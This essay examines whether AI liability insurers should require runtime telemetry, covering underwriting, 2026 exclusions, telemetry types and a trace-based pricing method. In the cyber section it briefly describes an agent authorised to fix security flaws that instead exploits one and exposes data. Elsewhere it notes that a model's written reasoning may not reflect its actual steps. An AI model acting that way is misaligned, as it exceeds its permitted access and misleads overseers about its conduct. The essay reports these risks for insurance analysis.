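# Should AI liability insurers require runtime telemetry from the systems they cover?

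## How liability insurance works and how it treats AI

Liability insurance pays when someone else holds the policyholder responsible for a harm. It covers legal defence and any damages or settlement. Most businesses carry several such policies, and much of the wording was written before companies began handing work to AI systems. Insurers are now working out which AI harms to cover and what to charge. Under one proposal, they would insure only customers who share runtime telemetry, which is data that software records automatically while an AI system is in use. Whether that is a good idea depends on what an insurer needs to know about a customer and how much of it an application form already reveals.

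### From a wrong answer to an insurance claim

In 2022 Air Canada's customer-service chatbot told a passenger about a refund policy that did not exist. The airline refused to honour it, so the passenger took the airline to a Canadian tribunal and won. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the airline's bill at CAD 812, which is too small a loss to need insurance.

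A modern version could be much larger. Suppose a travel company replaces its chatbot with an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools, so that it can rebook flights and issue refunds as well as talk about them. For a month the agent tells customers that a non-refundable fare is refundable. Three thousand people buy the fare, the company refuses their refunds, and they sue together for $900,000. A clerk who misread the fare rules would have misled a few dozen people before a colleague noticed. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives a similar example from a factory, where a miscalibrated AI vision system passes an entire defective production run, turning one bad unit into thousands of identical claims.

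The travel company is the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system. It rents the underlying model from a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, perhaps through a software firm that built the agent. The customers are the injured third parties. When they sue, the company passes the lawsuit to its insurer, which checks whether the policy covers this kind of harm and whether an exclusion (a clause that removes a category of loss from the cover) applies. If the insurer accepts the claim, it pays for the defence and usually has a say in any settlement. It may also refuse to pay even for the defence. CSIS cites a Delaware ruling of February 2026 that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend the company against thousands of social media addiction claims.

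Suppose the insurer accepts the claim, and the defence costs $300,000 on top of the $900,000. The policy has a deductible, the part of each loss that the company pays itself, and a limit, the most the insurer will pay. For a loss X above the deductible D, with a limit L, the insurer pays the smaller of L and X − D. Here the deductible is $50,000 and the limit, which includes defence costs, is $1 million. X − D is $1.15 million, so the insurer pays $1 million and the company pays the remaining $200,000.

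The company can recover little of that from the model provider, so it bears most of the risk. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the preceding twelve months, and CSIS found comparable terms at other providers. A company that spends $60,000 a year on the model can recover at most $60,000, whatever its customers lost. The large providers promise to cover intellectual-property claims against their customers, but that promise doesn't cover a refund dispute.

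If the agent had instead paid refunds to people who were owed nothing, the company would have lost its own money and nobody would have sued. Insurers call that a first-party loss, and a pure liability policy does not pay for it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the firms that deploy agents, the firms that build them and the model providers all need both first-party and liability cover. The report's lead author, one of 37, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and so has a stake in the market the report describes.

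### What the premium has to cover

Underwriting is deciding whether to insure a risk, on what terms, and at what price, called the premium. If an underwriter expects one travel company in a hundred to have a claim each year, and the average claim to cost the insurer $400,000, each policy costs $4,000 a year in expected claims. The insurer also has to cover staff, commissions, profit and a return on the capital it must hold against bad years, so it might charge a premium of $6,000. The loss ratio, which is claims costs divided by premiums earned, is then about 67 percent.

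That calculation assumes that the companies are similar. Suppose half of them supervise their agents closely and face a 0.5 percent yearly chance of a claim, while the other half face 1.5 percent. Expected claims are $2,000 for a careful company and $6,000 for a careless one. An insurer that cannot tell them apart bases both premiums on the average, $4,000. Some careful companies notice that they are overpaying and drop out, so the average cost of those who remain rises towards $6,000 and the insurer has to raise the premium. This is called adverse selection. Trout and colleagues think AI agents are especially prone to it, because two agents that give customers financial advice can look identical on a form even if only one has output filters and a human who checks its work. Insurers admit the problem. In a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London market, which CSIS quotes,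 the market's trade association concluded that "insurers are remote to insureds' use of AI".

Moral hazard arises after the sale, when being insured gives the policyholder less reason to prevent losses. Before it bought cover, the travel company may have paid an employee to check the agent's refund promises. Now that an insurer covers the first million dollars of loss, the company could save money by cutting that job. Deductibles and limits are the traditional remedy because they leave the policyholder with something to lose, but the insurer still learns that the checks have stopped only when a claim comes in.

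Judging by their public statements, I think insurers fear accumulation risk most, because of how the losses could add up.

An insurer with 1,000 such policies collects $6 million in premiums and expects ten claims a year. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is about three, and a year with twenty or more claims, enough to exceed the premiums, should happen roughly once in three hundred years. But if a model provider ships a faulty update that sets off claims from 300 policyholders at once, the insurer owes $120 million. According to Trout and colleagues, over 80 percent of deployments depend on just three model providers.

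Insurers normally pass some of this risk to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers. A reinsurer may take a fixed share of every premium and every loss, or pay only for losses above an agreed amount. Either way, it relies on spreading its risk across many insurers. If its other client insurers also cover businesses that run the same model, they can all have large losses in the same year.

### Which policy would pay

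A business with no AI policy has to look for cover in its existing policies. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) compares how well the main types of policy cover losses caused by AI agents, and the table applies that comparison to the travel company.

| Type of policy | What usually has to happen | A loss that fits | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, or "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation | The agent wrongly tells a traveller with an allergy that a meal is safe | Purely financial loss, including the refund suit |
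| Technology errors and omissions | A faulty product or service costs a client money | A software firm's faulty agent costs the travel company money | Unclear wording on false outputs, bias or gradual decline in performance |
| Cyber | Usually a security, privacy or media event | An attacker manipulates the agent into leaking customer data | The agent errs and there is no breach |
| Standalone AI liability | The AI system itself performs badly | The refund suit | Limited capacity and few precedents for claims |

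The boundaries between policies are less settled than they look in a table. In Andrews's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, insurance lawyer Thomas Bentz said the industry is still working out whether general liability or cyber insurance covers a bodily injury caused by an AI program. Daniel Woods, a researcher at the insurer Coalition, suggested in the same article that a business with errors and omissions cover may be able to claim for some incorrect chatbot outputs. That cover is probably the travel company's best hope among its older policies.

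Insurers call this kind of cover "silent AI", which Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) defines as AI-related risk that a policy neither explicitly covers nor excludes. The policyholder doesn't find out whether it is covered until it makes a claim, and the insurer has collected no premium for the risk. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent. The exact figure may be unreliable because few people measure exposure that nobody prices, but no source here disputes that most of the exposure sits in older policies.

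### The exclusions of 2026

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers base their policies on. In January 2026 it introduced three optional endorsements, which are pages an insurer can attach to a policy to change it. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes which harms arising out of generative AI each one excludes. CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, so the traveller with the allergy could still bring a covered claim. CG 35 08 applies to separate cover for products and completed work, and excludes bodily injury and property damage.

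Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, removes cover in one sentence and then defines generative AI as any machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses. This definition includes practically every current AI agent, because developers build them on language models.

None of the three forms would affect the refund suit, which general liability insurance was never suited to cover. The insurer W.R. Berkley has written an exclusion that would affect it. The exclusion is for errors and omissions, directors and officers, and fiduciary policies, and it bars coverage for claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS objects that a defendant could lose coverage merely because the plaintiff's lawyer mentioned AI in the complaint.

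It is much harder to say how many businesses have lost cover so far. CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed to use AI exclusions, and cites reporting that state regulators approved over 80 percent of requests. But a filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion without requiring it to, and AIG, which filed, has said it has no current plans to use its own. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expects rapid adoption but says that the extent may stay unknown until renewals come in, and that insurers could lose customers over aggressive exclusions. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" from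 broad exclusions. Hinton (2026) writes in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* that many companies have already lost AI cover, drawing on an interview with Erin Kenneally, whose own company aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risk.

### Cyber policies and separate AI cover

Cyber insurers, by contrast, have mostly been clarifying how their existing terms apply to AI. In August 2026 Reuters reported that MSIG, QBE, Beazley and others were reviewing their policy wording because an agent can cause a loss with no attacker involved (*As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, Claims Journal, 2026). For example, a company might give an agent access to its network to fix security flaws, and the agent might instead exploit one, move through the company's systems and expose sensitive data. Because there is no hacker and the agent's initial access is authorised, a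 policy that requires a security event may not apply. Some insurers were also discussing narrower exclusions, such as one for a single model that causes losses at many organisations at once.

A separate market for AI liability insurance is growing. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* gives limits of $2 million to $50 million for standalone policies, and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. The specialist Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC up to $50 million. Munich Re has sold a different product since 2018, which pays when a model's measured performance falls below an agreed threshold. These sellers differ widely in what they ask to see of a customer's systems.

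The newest entrant is Cowbell, whose policy for smaller American businesses becomes available on January 1, 2027. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a trigger called an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authorised scope, acting without a required approval or producing inaccurate output. The policy may cover defence costs, damages and unrecovered money that an agent sent because it was manipulated or a control failed, so it could apply to both versions of the travel company's loss.

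These limits are ample for a travel company but very small for a model provider. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. For scale, Munich Re put the global cyber insurance market at nearly $15 billion in 2025. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, since existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market should develop as it did for cyber. The new products give their argument some support, but they don't show that anyone has priced the coverage correctly.

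### A short claims record and a moving system

Underwriters have decades of claims data for pricing warehouse fires but very little for AI agents, and the few AI cases do not cluster around a typical cost. CSIS compares Air Canada's cost of CAD 812 with Anthropic's $1.5 billion, a difference of six orders of magnitude.

Lawsuit counts are a poor measure of AI risk. AI-related suits in the United States rose 978 percent between 2021 and 2025, according to a Gallagher study cited by Insurance Journal, but about 23 percent of the cases were patent and copyright disputes, and the count doesn't show how many systems ran without trouble. AIUC tried to account for this by comparing incidents with usage. In its analysis, presented by Trout and colleagues, AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350 percent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about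 80 percent over the period. Trout and colleagues call the data too noisy for strong conclusions, and they think the worst individual losses are getting bigger.

More claims data would help, but past claims involve systems that have since changed. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task an agent can complete unaided doubles roughly every four months, or about three times during a one-year policy. Customers also change how they use their agents. Suppose the travel company applies for insurance in January, when an employee approves every refund over $100. In April the model provider replaces the model. In June the company lets the agent approve refunds of up to $1,000 on its own and assigns it to the busiest routes. The insurer's price is still based on the January application, and unless the policy requires the company to report such changes, the insurer may not learn of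 them until the next renewal.

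## What runtime telemetry is and what requiring it could mean

The software behind the travel company's agent probably recorded the new model in April and the higher refund limit in June as each change happened. Such records are runtime telemetry. Two people who favour requiring it may want very different contracts. An insurer could ask for only those two entries, or for every word the agent exchanges with customers. It could ask the company just to keep the records, or to stream them to the insurer and let the insurer switch the agent off.

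### Five kinds of data from one agent

The least revealing kind of telemetry covers settings: which model version the agent runs, which safeguards are on, and what the agent may do without approval. For the travel company, one entry shows a new model on April 14 and another shows an increase in the approval limit from $100 to $1,000 on June 3, and neither includes customer information.

Usage counts show how much work the agent does. For example, it might handle 40,000 conversations in June and issue 5,000 refunds worth $1.1 million. A competitor would want these figures, but they don't identify any customer.

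Records of safeguards and human overrides show how often a filter blocks a reply, how often the agent hands a case to an employee, and how often that employee overrules it. In May, under the old limit, staff review 2,000 refunds and reject 60, but in June they review 150 and reject four. An insurer could tell from those numbers that staff had stopped reviewing most refunds. The numbers are easy to misread, because a month with no rejections could mean that the agent made no mistakes or that staff approved everything without looking.

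Tool-call logs record individual actions. Each time the agent uses the refund tool, the software logs the booking number, amount, time and result. An insurer could use these logs to spot two refunds on one booking. Anyone who also had access to the booking system could identify the customers.

The fullest record is a trace, which shows in order what happened during one run of an agent: the customer's message, the fare rules the agent looked up, its tool calls, any approvals, and its reply. Only the text in the traces would have shown the error behind the $900,000 lawsuit. The agent didn't need a refund tool to make its false promises, the settings looked normal, a polite sentence about fares contained nothing for the filter to block, and sales probably rose. An insurer that received everything except the text might have first learned of the problem from the lawsuit.

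Some traces also include the reasoning that a model writes out while working toward an answer. In July 2026, AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response argues against relying on that reasoning because it may not match the steps the model actually took. AIUC prefers what it calls execution records: inputs and outputs, retrieved content, tool calls with their results, permissions, human approvals, and the consequences of each action. That preference seems right for settling a dispute, although AIUC's own standard for agents still lists reasoning traces as optional to log.

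No single firm holds all of this data. The model provider knows the model version and the volume of use, and it processes the text that passes through the model. A model usually outputs a request for a tool call, which the customer's software then carries out. The provider may therefore see that the agent requested a $900 refund without seeing whether an employee approved it or whether the money left the account. The travel company, or the software firm that built the agent, holds those records. If the travel company runs a downloadable model on its own servers, no model provider has a copy of any of this data.

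These firms may also record the same event in different ways. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes a common information model for such records. Under a logging standard summarised by VDE, a German engineering association, software writes entries during routine operation and automated checks, and when a person intervenes. The entries therefore cover the employee's approvals as well as the agent's actions.

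### Five strengths of requirement

The weakest requirement is that the company keep logs. The insurer doesn't receive them, but the evidence should exist if a customer sues. This requirement is of little use without a minimum retention period. A customer may sue six months after talking to the agent, and a company that deletes its logs after 30 days could still say that it keeps logs.

A stronger clause requires the policyholder to give the insurer the logs after a claim. The insurer's claims staff would then read only the logged conversations with the passengers who sued.

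Periodic summaries reach the insurer even when nothing has gone wrong. The travel company might send a page each quarter with its refund totals and the share of refunds that staff rejected. Since the policyholder would normally compile that page, the insurer has to trust the figures or pay someone to check them.

A live feed delivers data to the insurer within minutes or hours. The insurer can use that data to prevent a loss only if its staff or software can recognise the problem and it has a quick way to warn the company.

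The strongest clause lets the insurer order the company to change the agent, for example by restoring the $100 limit, or to suspend it. That might stop an error in its first week that would otherwise last a month. But a false alarm might also take the agent offline on the busiest weekend of the year, and the contract would have to specify who pays for the lost bookings.

The table combines the two scales for the travel company.

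| Data | Keep | Produce after a claim | Send summaries | Live feed | Order a change or halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings and model version | A dated history of changes | The settings on the day of the loss | A quarterly list of changes | An alert when the refund limit rises | Insurer restores the $100 limit |
| Usage counts | Monthly totals | Totals for the month of the loss | Refunds per quarter | A running refund total | Insurer caps daily refunds |
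| Safeguard triggers and overrides | A log of blocks and rejections | Whether any safeguard fired | The quarterly rejection rate | An alert when reviews fall sharply | Insurer makes staff review more refunds |
| Tool calls | A record of every refund | The refunds in dispute | Refunds grouped by size | Each refund as it happens | Insurer suspends the refund tool |
| Full traces with text | Every conversation | Conversations with the people suing | A redacted sample | Every conversation as it happens | Insurer stops the agent after a false promise |

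A company might be willing to stream its model version to an insurer but refuse to hand over any conversations before a claim. The policyholder generally has to give up more with each step down the table or to the right, but there is no simple way to compare a step in one direction with a step in the other. A live feed of tool calls could expose thousands of customers, while the full text of a dozen disputed conversations would expose only twelve.

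An insurer can make any of these demands a condition of cover or offer a discount for meeting it. A company that refuses a condition gets no policy, and one that stops complying may lose a claim, while a company that forgoes a discount pays more. Trout and colleagues lean towards the discount, recommending "meaningfully lower premiums" for applicants who give outside evaluators deeper access. They report that cyber insurers offer up to 25 percent off for excellent security, and that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40 percent based on engineers' safety reports. On the travel company's $6,000 premium, a 25 percent discount would save $1,500 a year, which may not cover an engineer's time to set up and maintain a data feed.

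Insurers could also take a middle position. *Why continuous monitoring will define AI insurance*, published by the British law firm Browne Jacobson in August 2026, suggests that a customer without monitoring could face a higher retention (similar to a deductible), a lower limit for some losses, or no deal. If only one insurer will quote, a large enough penalty has much the same effect as making monitoring a condition of coverage.

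### How telemetry differs from forms, audits and tests

A questionnaire records what an applicant believes, or wants the insurer to believe. According to Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications*, Philadelphia Indemnity asks applicants to estimate the percentage of their revenue that comes from AI software or services. The travel company could truthfully answer zero because it sells travel, even though its AI agent handles every refund. Trout and colleagues write that policyholders often answer such forms incorrectly, through misunderstanding or on purpose.

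In an audit, an outsider checks that the controls exist and work. Tests go further and run the agent itself. In a performance evaluation, testers might give the refund agent 1,000 realistic fare questions and find that it gets 12 wrong. In red teaming, they try to make it fail, perhaps by getting it to refund a stranger's booking. If several agents work together, testers can also use chaos testing, in which they corrupt one agent's output to see whether the others catch the error.

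Unlike telemetry, these methods can reveal how an agent would respond to an attack that no customer has yet tried. But a test in March will not show that the company raised the refund limit in June, or that it never switched on the safeguard that the testers saw. An insurer that wants to know both how the agent would handle new attacks and how the company is actually running it needs telemetry as well as testing.

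A promise to report important changes would be a cheaper substitute for some telemetry. AIUC recommends that financial institutions reassess an AI system after changes such as a new model version, different approval thresholds or a different scale of use. An insurer could ask for notice of the same events. The travel company would then have had to report both the April and the June changes, without handing over any logs. But someone at the company has to remember the clause, whereas software records a new setting automatically.

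The word "monitoring" causes the most confusion here. Browne Jacobson uses it for error rates, detection of drift (a gradual change in the system's behaviour), override figures, audit logs and controls on updates. A company can do all of that for its own benefit without sending its insurer any data. An insurer that says it wants to see monitoring may only want to know that the customer does some.

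### Audits first, data from providers later

In July 2026, Trout and colleagues published a plan for how AI insurers could start using telemetry. The lead author works for AIUC, which sells insurance and runs a certification scheme, so the plan would create demand for AIUC's products. The co-authors include staff of QBE, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the report states that authorship does not imply endorsement by their employers.

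The plan lists signals that a model provider or cloud company might supply about a policyholder. They fall roughly into the kinds of data described above:

- The settings include the model version, whether the provider's content filter is on, the structure of the system prompt (the standing instructions that a business gives the model), and how often the business replaces the access keys that its software uses.
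- For usage, an insurer could see the pattern of requests, how often the customer hits the provider's rate limits, and the ratio of text going in to text coming out, which gives a clue to what kind of work the system does.
- On safeguards, the provider could report how often it blocks the customer's requests. Traces could show whether the points at which a human should approve an action are working as designed.
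- Tool-call data would cover which tools the agent uses, how often and in what order, and how many of those calls move money, run code or write to outside systems.
- Anonymised totals of the agent's outputs by topic could reveal that a customer-support agent has begun to give financial advice.

The last signal is meant to reveal something about the text without sharing the text itself. It would catch an agent that starts doing a different kind of work, but would probably miss the false refund promises, because a travel company's agent is supposed to talk about refunds.

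Insurers would start with audits rather than these signals. In the first stage, an auditor examines the customer's technical safeguards, operating practices and legal policies. Testers repeat performance evaluations or red teaming frequently, for instance every quarter, and the auditor repeats the full review every year. Trout and colleagues suggest two rounds of audit with time for repairs in between. A company keeps its terms if it fixes the problems; otherwise it pays more or loses the policy at renewal. Trout and colleagues accept that this takes a lot of work because the audits are partly meant to find out which controls reduce losses and which deployment patterns are associated with claims.

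The second stage moves much of the work to suppliers. Model providers and cloud companies already hold much of the data, so they could pass it to insurers with little effort from the policyholder, as some cloud companies now do in cyber insurance. This should make cover affordable for smaller firms that could not justify a long audit. High-risk and unusual deployments would still get audits.

Logs also matter in the first stage, where Trout and colleagues want policyholders to keep version histories, tool-call logs, and inputs and outputs so that claims staff can reconstruct a failure. They expect few claims to be large enough to justify using all these records. In the table above, this approach is in the bottom row, at the two weakest strengths. The second stage's data partnerships are mostly higher up and further to the right, where the insurer sees less detail but sees it while the agent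 is running.

Their recommendations are narrower than their list. They advise insurers to begin working with providers to track how much AI a customer uses, which safeguards it has enabled, and only "potentially" how often those safeguards are triggered. They do not propose that insurers refuse cover today to anyone without a live feed. The plan depends on model providers agreeing to tell insurers about their paying customers, which some providers might prefer not to do.

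### What insurers ask for in 2026

Among the sellers of AI cover whose demands are public, AIUC has the clearest logging requirement. It is part of AIUC-1, the standard AIUC uses to certify agents. The July 2026 version, which AIUC attached to its consultation response, requires logs of inputs, processing steps and outputs, with suitable retention periods and access controls. A separate requirement is to track all tool calls. Recording an agent's full chain of actions is optional, as is making the logs tamper-evident so that an investigator could detect deleted or altered entries.

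Auditors check these logs but may not read many of them. *Log model activity*, myctrl.tools' copy of an earlier version of the requirement, marks logging as mandatory and calls for a check every 12 months. The typical evidence is a screenshot of the logging code or settings, or a few example entries. The standard puts more weight on tests, which outside experts must repeat at least every three months for risks such as false outputs and unauthorised tool calls.

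AIUC's worked example is also a refund agent. To control unauthorised refunds, a company would restrict which payment tools the agent can use, cap its transactions, and keep records of its tool calls, while an assessor tries to make the agent break the rules. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplementary control, so the travel company could, in principle, stop having an employee approve large refunds and still hold a certificate.

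The voice-AI company ElevenLabs was the first to go live with a policy backed by this certificate. Its agents went through 5,835 technical tests across 14 risk categories. ElevenLabs also applies automated checks to all calls, but it presents them as part of its own safety work and mentions no feed to an insurer. In *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, says "we're going to be tracking, where does it go wrong", but the article goes on to describe independent audits, with insurance prices that reflect how safe the system is.

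Munich Re needs a different kind of data because it guarantees a model's performance and pays only when measured performance drops too far. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes an assessment of how the customer develops, updates and monitors its model, and a quantitative analysis of the model's input and output data. The model's quality and stability determine the premium. In an interview with Emerj, a publisher of AI business research, Munich Re's Berger described clients comparing a model's results with real-world data to see how its performance changes. Somebody has to keep making that comparison to establish whether the guarantee pays. Business Insurance's *Mosaic teams with Munich Re on AI coverage* describes a related product that responds automatically once performance breaches an agreed threshold. Payment therefore depends on telemetry, though that telemetry may consist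 of a single percentage and include no conversations.

Armilla's cover worked in a similar way when it launched in 2025. According to *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times article republished by Armilla, the insurer could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 percent to 85 percent, but not for a single mistake. To prove such a fall, the travel company would need graded samples of conversations from before and after, which would give it a practical reason to keep text logs even if nobody required them. If the agent was 95 percent correct throughout, the false refund promises might not have triggered the policy.

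Armilla appears to reward telemetry today. Its *Let's Build the Market for Insurable AI Together* lists monitoring, evaluations and audits as additional inputs to underwriting. It invites makers of observability software, which records what an AI system does, to feed their "risk signals" into Armilla's decisions, and tells them that good governance can earn their clients lower premiums. It does not describe any of this as compulsory. *Armilla AI*, from Lloyd's, attributes the company's underwriting ability to independent model evaluations and audits, which are assessments rather than data feeds.

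Testudo, which sells liability cover for generative AI, needs much less. It told S&P Global Market Intelligence that it can give a quote within an hour from high-level facts about the customer's business, its AI application and its model provider. The "active liability monitoring" that Testudo advertises scans American lawsuits, not the customer's systems.

Cowbell's announcement of its January 2027 policy, as Insurance Journal reported it, contains no telemetry condition. The policy can pay to investigate an incident, isolate the agent and preserve evidence. Records are still valuable for showing that coverage was triggered, because a customer that says its agent acted without a required approval will have to show what approval it required and that nobody gave it.

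HSB, a Munich Re company, sells to small businesses through other insurers. Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses* explains that those insurers will add the AI cover to their existing business policies once regulators approve. A shop that buys AI cover as part of a general policy is unlikely to be asked for a live data feed, but HSB's public description leaves this unclear, and HSB refers readers to the coverage form for the terms. QBE's position is also unclear. Four of its employees helped write the plan for data partnerships, but that is not evidence that QBE's own policies ask for the data.

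Some cyber insurers have no separate AI policy to attach a condition to. Hurley reports in *How to prepare as cyberinsurers incorporate AI risks* that Coalition lists model monitoring among ten controls for reducing AI risk, without saying that cover depends on it. At-Bay has deliberately left AI out of its policy wording, and Adam Tyra, an At-Bay executive, said the customer's loss is what matters for coverage.

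This evidence comes from standards, marketing and press coverage because most of the contracts are not public. Armilla warns that descriptions on its website do not change the terms of any policy. An insurer could also add a logging condition for one large customer without announcing it. In the public evidence, though, sellers go no further than logging and measured performance. None describes a live feed to the insurer or a power to halt an agent as a standard condition of cover.

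Two forecasts suggest that insurers' terms will get tougher. Browne Jacobson thinks monitoring could become a minimum control, as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) did in cyber insurance. Diana Kelley of Noma Security, which sells security software for AI agents, told Hurley that insurers will probably want a record of the inputs an agent received, the tools it used and the outputs it produced. Kelley said the products that can supply such a record vary in maturity, so an insurer that demanded full traces now would turn away some customers who could not yet produce them.

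## Whether telemetry helps an insurer price cover and settle claims

An insurer has a reason to turn customers away over missing records only if those records would change what it charges or pays. The argument for telemetry is that two companies of the same size, in the same sector and with the same model can have very different expected losses, and a record of what their agents do should show which company is riskier. Few people dispute that the losses differ. Zhu notes that a model poses modest risk as a drafting tool under constant supervision and far more once a company connects it to a payment system. But nobody has publicly tested, on claims involving AI agents, whether telemetry measures the difference well enough to set a price.

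### Usage as a measure of exposure

Exposure is the amount of activity that could lead to a claim, such as the miles a car covers in a year. *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, an article by the consultant Joerg Proeve in Insurance Thought Leadership, reports that insurers adding AI to standard technology cover still estimate exposure from revenue, headcount and sector. Suppose two travel companies each have revenue of $20 million. One company's AI agent handles 40,000 conversations a month, while the other's is on trial and handles 2,000. If each conversation is equally likely to produce a false promise, the first company has twenty times the exposure but pays the same premium.

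Trout and colleagues would rather measure exposure by counting API calls (requests from a customer's software to the model) or tokens (the fragments of text the model processes). In outline, their pricing formula multiplies severity, probability and exposure, then adjusts for the system's design, the sector, accumulation risk and profit. An insurer that gets exposure wrong by a factor of twenty therefore gets the premium wrong by the same factor. Trout and colleagues expect usage-based prices to attract light users, who would no longer subsidise heavy ones.

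Token counts, though, are a poor guide to the consequences of an agent's work. An agent that summarises contracts may process millions of tokens a day without changing anything, while a refund agent can pay out $1,000 using a few hundred tokens. Zhu treats the authority a company delegates to its agent as a primary rating variable, which suggests that an insurer should count refunds issued or records changed and consider those counts alongside the approval limits.

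The closest evidence from real claims comes from cyber insurance. Insurance Business' *Leaked data found to be key signal in cyber claims analysis* reports that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that the number of a company's internet-facing addresses can track cyber claims more closely than revenue or employee count. Reinsurance News describes another Gallagher Re analysis, of more than 47,000 companies and 1,000 claims. The 20% of companies with the worst technical risk scores were over twice as likely to make a claim as the 20% with the best, and over three times as likely to make a ransomware claim.

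Company size could explain some of that. Gallagher Re's *Scanning the Horizon* (2024) itself notes that many technical signals correlate highly with revenue, because a larger firm has more computers, more staff to deceive and more money to steal. *Beyond revenue*, by Pocock, Poynter and Dyson, tested whether measures of a company's digital footprint help predict claim frequency once the insurer already knows its revenue, industry and country, and found that they do. So the premise holds in cyber insurance, at least for how often companies claim.

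That result is harder to apply to AI. Cyber insurers can collect these data by scanning a company from outside, but Proeve points out that a scan of a public chatbot doesn't show the agent's authority or approval thresholds. The AI equivalent has to come from inside the company. Measuring a twofold difference in cyber risk also took more than 1,000 claims. The insurer imagined earlier, with 1,000 policies and ten claims a year, would need a century to collect that many. Telemetry will be of little use for pricing unless insurers pool their claims data. Trout and colleagues recommend a shared incident database.

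### From a log to a price

In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), at two Chinese universities, present the most detailed method for turning telemetry into a premium. They call it trace-economic underwriting, and they price a single run of an agent for a particular customer and task, instead of the product or the company.

Software first reads the log and sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting. Fixed rules then score the action on five dimensions:

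- irreversibility, from 0 for reading a file to 1 for a permanent deletion
- blast radius, meaning how many files, records or outside parties the action affects
- uncertainty about whether the agent chose the right action
- timing within the run
- attribution, or how clearly the log would show that the agent caused a loss

An action's score is its irreversibility multiplied by a weighted sum of the other four factors. An action that changes nothing therefore scores zero, however uncertain or wide-ranging it is.

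A run's score is 60 percent of the average score for all its actions plus 40 percent of the average for the worst fifth, so that one dangerous step still noticeably affects the score when dozens of others are harmless. A curve with two adjustable parameters converts that score into a probability of a claim.

In one worked example, a coding agent repairs a date parser and then runs a migration on a live database. Eight of its ten actions only read or test, and these score zero. The parser edit scores 0.081 and the migration scores 0.621. Xu and colleagues combine these scores into a run score of 0.290 and a failure probability of 22 percent. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453.

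That figure depends heavily on small choices. The example uses only the migration's score of 0.621, but the worst fifth of ten actions is two actions, and their average score is 0.351. With 0.351, the failure probability would be about 13 percent, below the example's 15 percent alert threshold, and the expected loss would be about $3,800.

Next come the terms of the policy. The insurer's expected payment, L, is

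L = p v (1 − ρ) E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the probability of a claim, v is the attribution discount, and ρ is the share of the loss that the customer keeps in addition to the deductible. S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible, C is the policy limit, and E is the average over possible losses. Suppose a run has a 2 percent chance of causing a $100,000 loss, the deductible is $10,000, the limit is above $100,000, v is 0.8 and ρ is zero. The insurer would pay $90,000 on a valid claim, so L = 0.02 × 0.8 × $90,000 = $1,440.

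Oddly, under the formula, a customer with worse records would get a cheaper quote, because the insurer would expect to pay fewer of that customer's claims. If poorer logs reduced v to 0.5, for example, L would fall to $900.

The premium adds a charge for bad outcomes:

P = (1 + θ) L + λ CVaR95

CVaR95 is the average payment across the worst 5 percent of outcomes, and θ and λ are loadings that the insurer chooses. In the example, the insurer pays $90,000 in 1.6 percent of cases, so the average across the worst 5 percent is $28,800. With the paper's default settings of 0.05 for θ and 0.3 for λ, the premium is $1,512 + $8,640 = $10,152, most of which is the $8,640 charge for the tail.

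Xu and colleagues also found that better information did not keep an insurer solvent in their simulated portfolios. With λ at 0.3, premiums covered claims and administrative costs in only 23.8 percent of trials. Raising λ to 1 increased that to 79.8 percent, but fewer customers bought cover.

### How much of the gain is built in

The main result comes from a simulated portfolio of 25,000 runs, in which a flat price for each AI product missed the expected loss by $17,700 on average, while the trace-based price missed it by $569. Much of this 97 percent reduction in error follows from how the simulation works.

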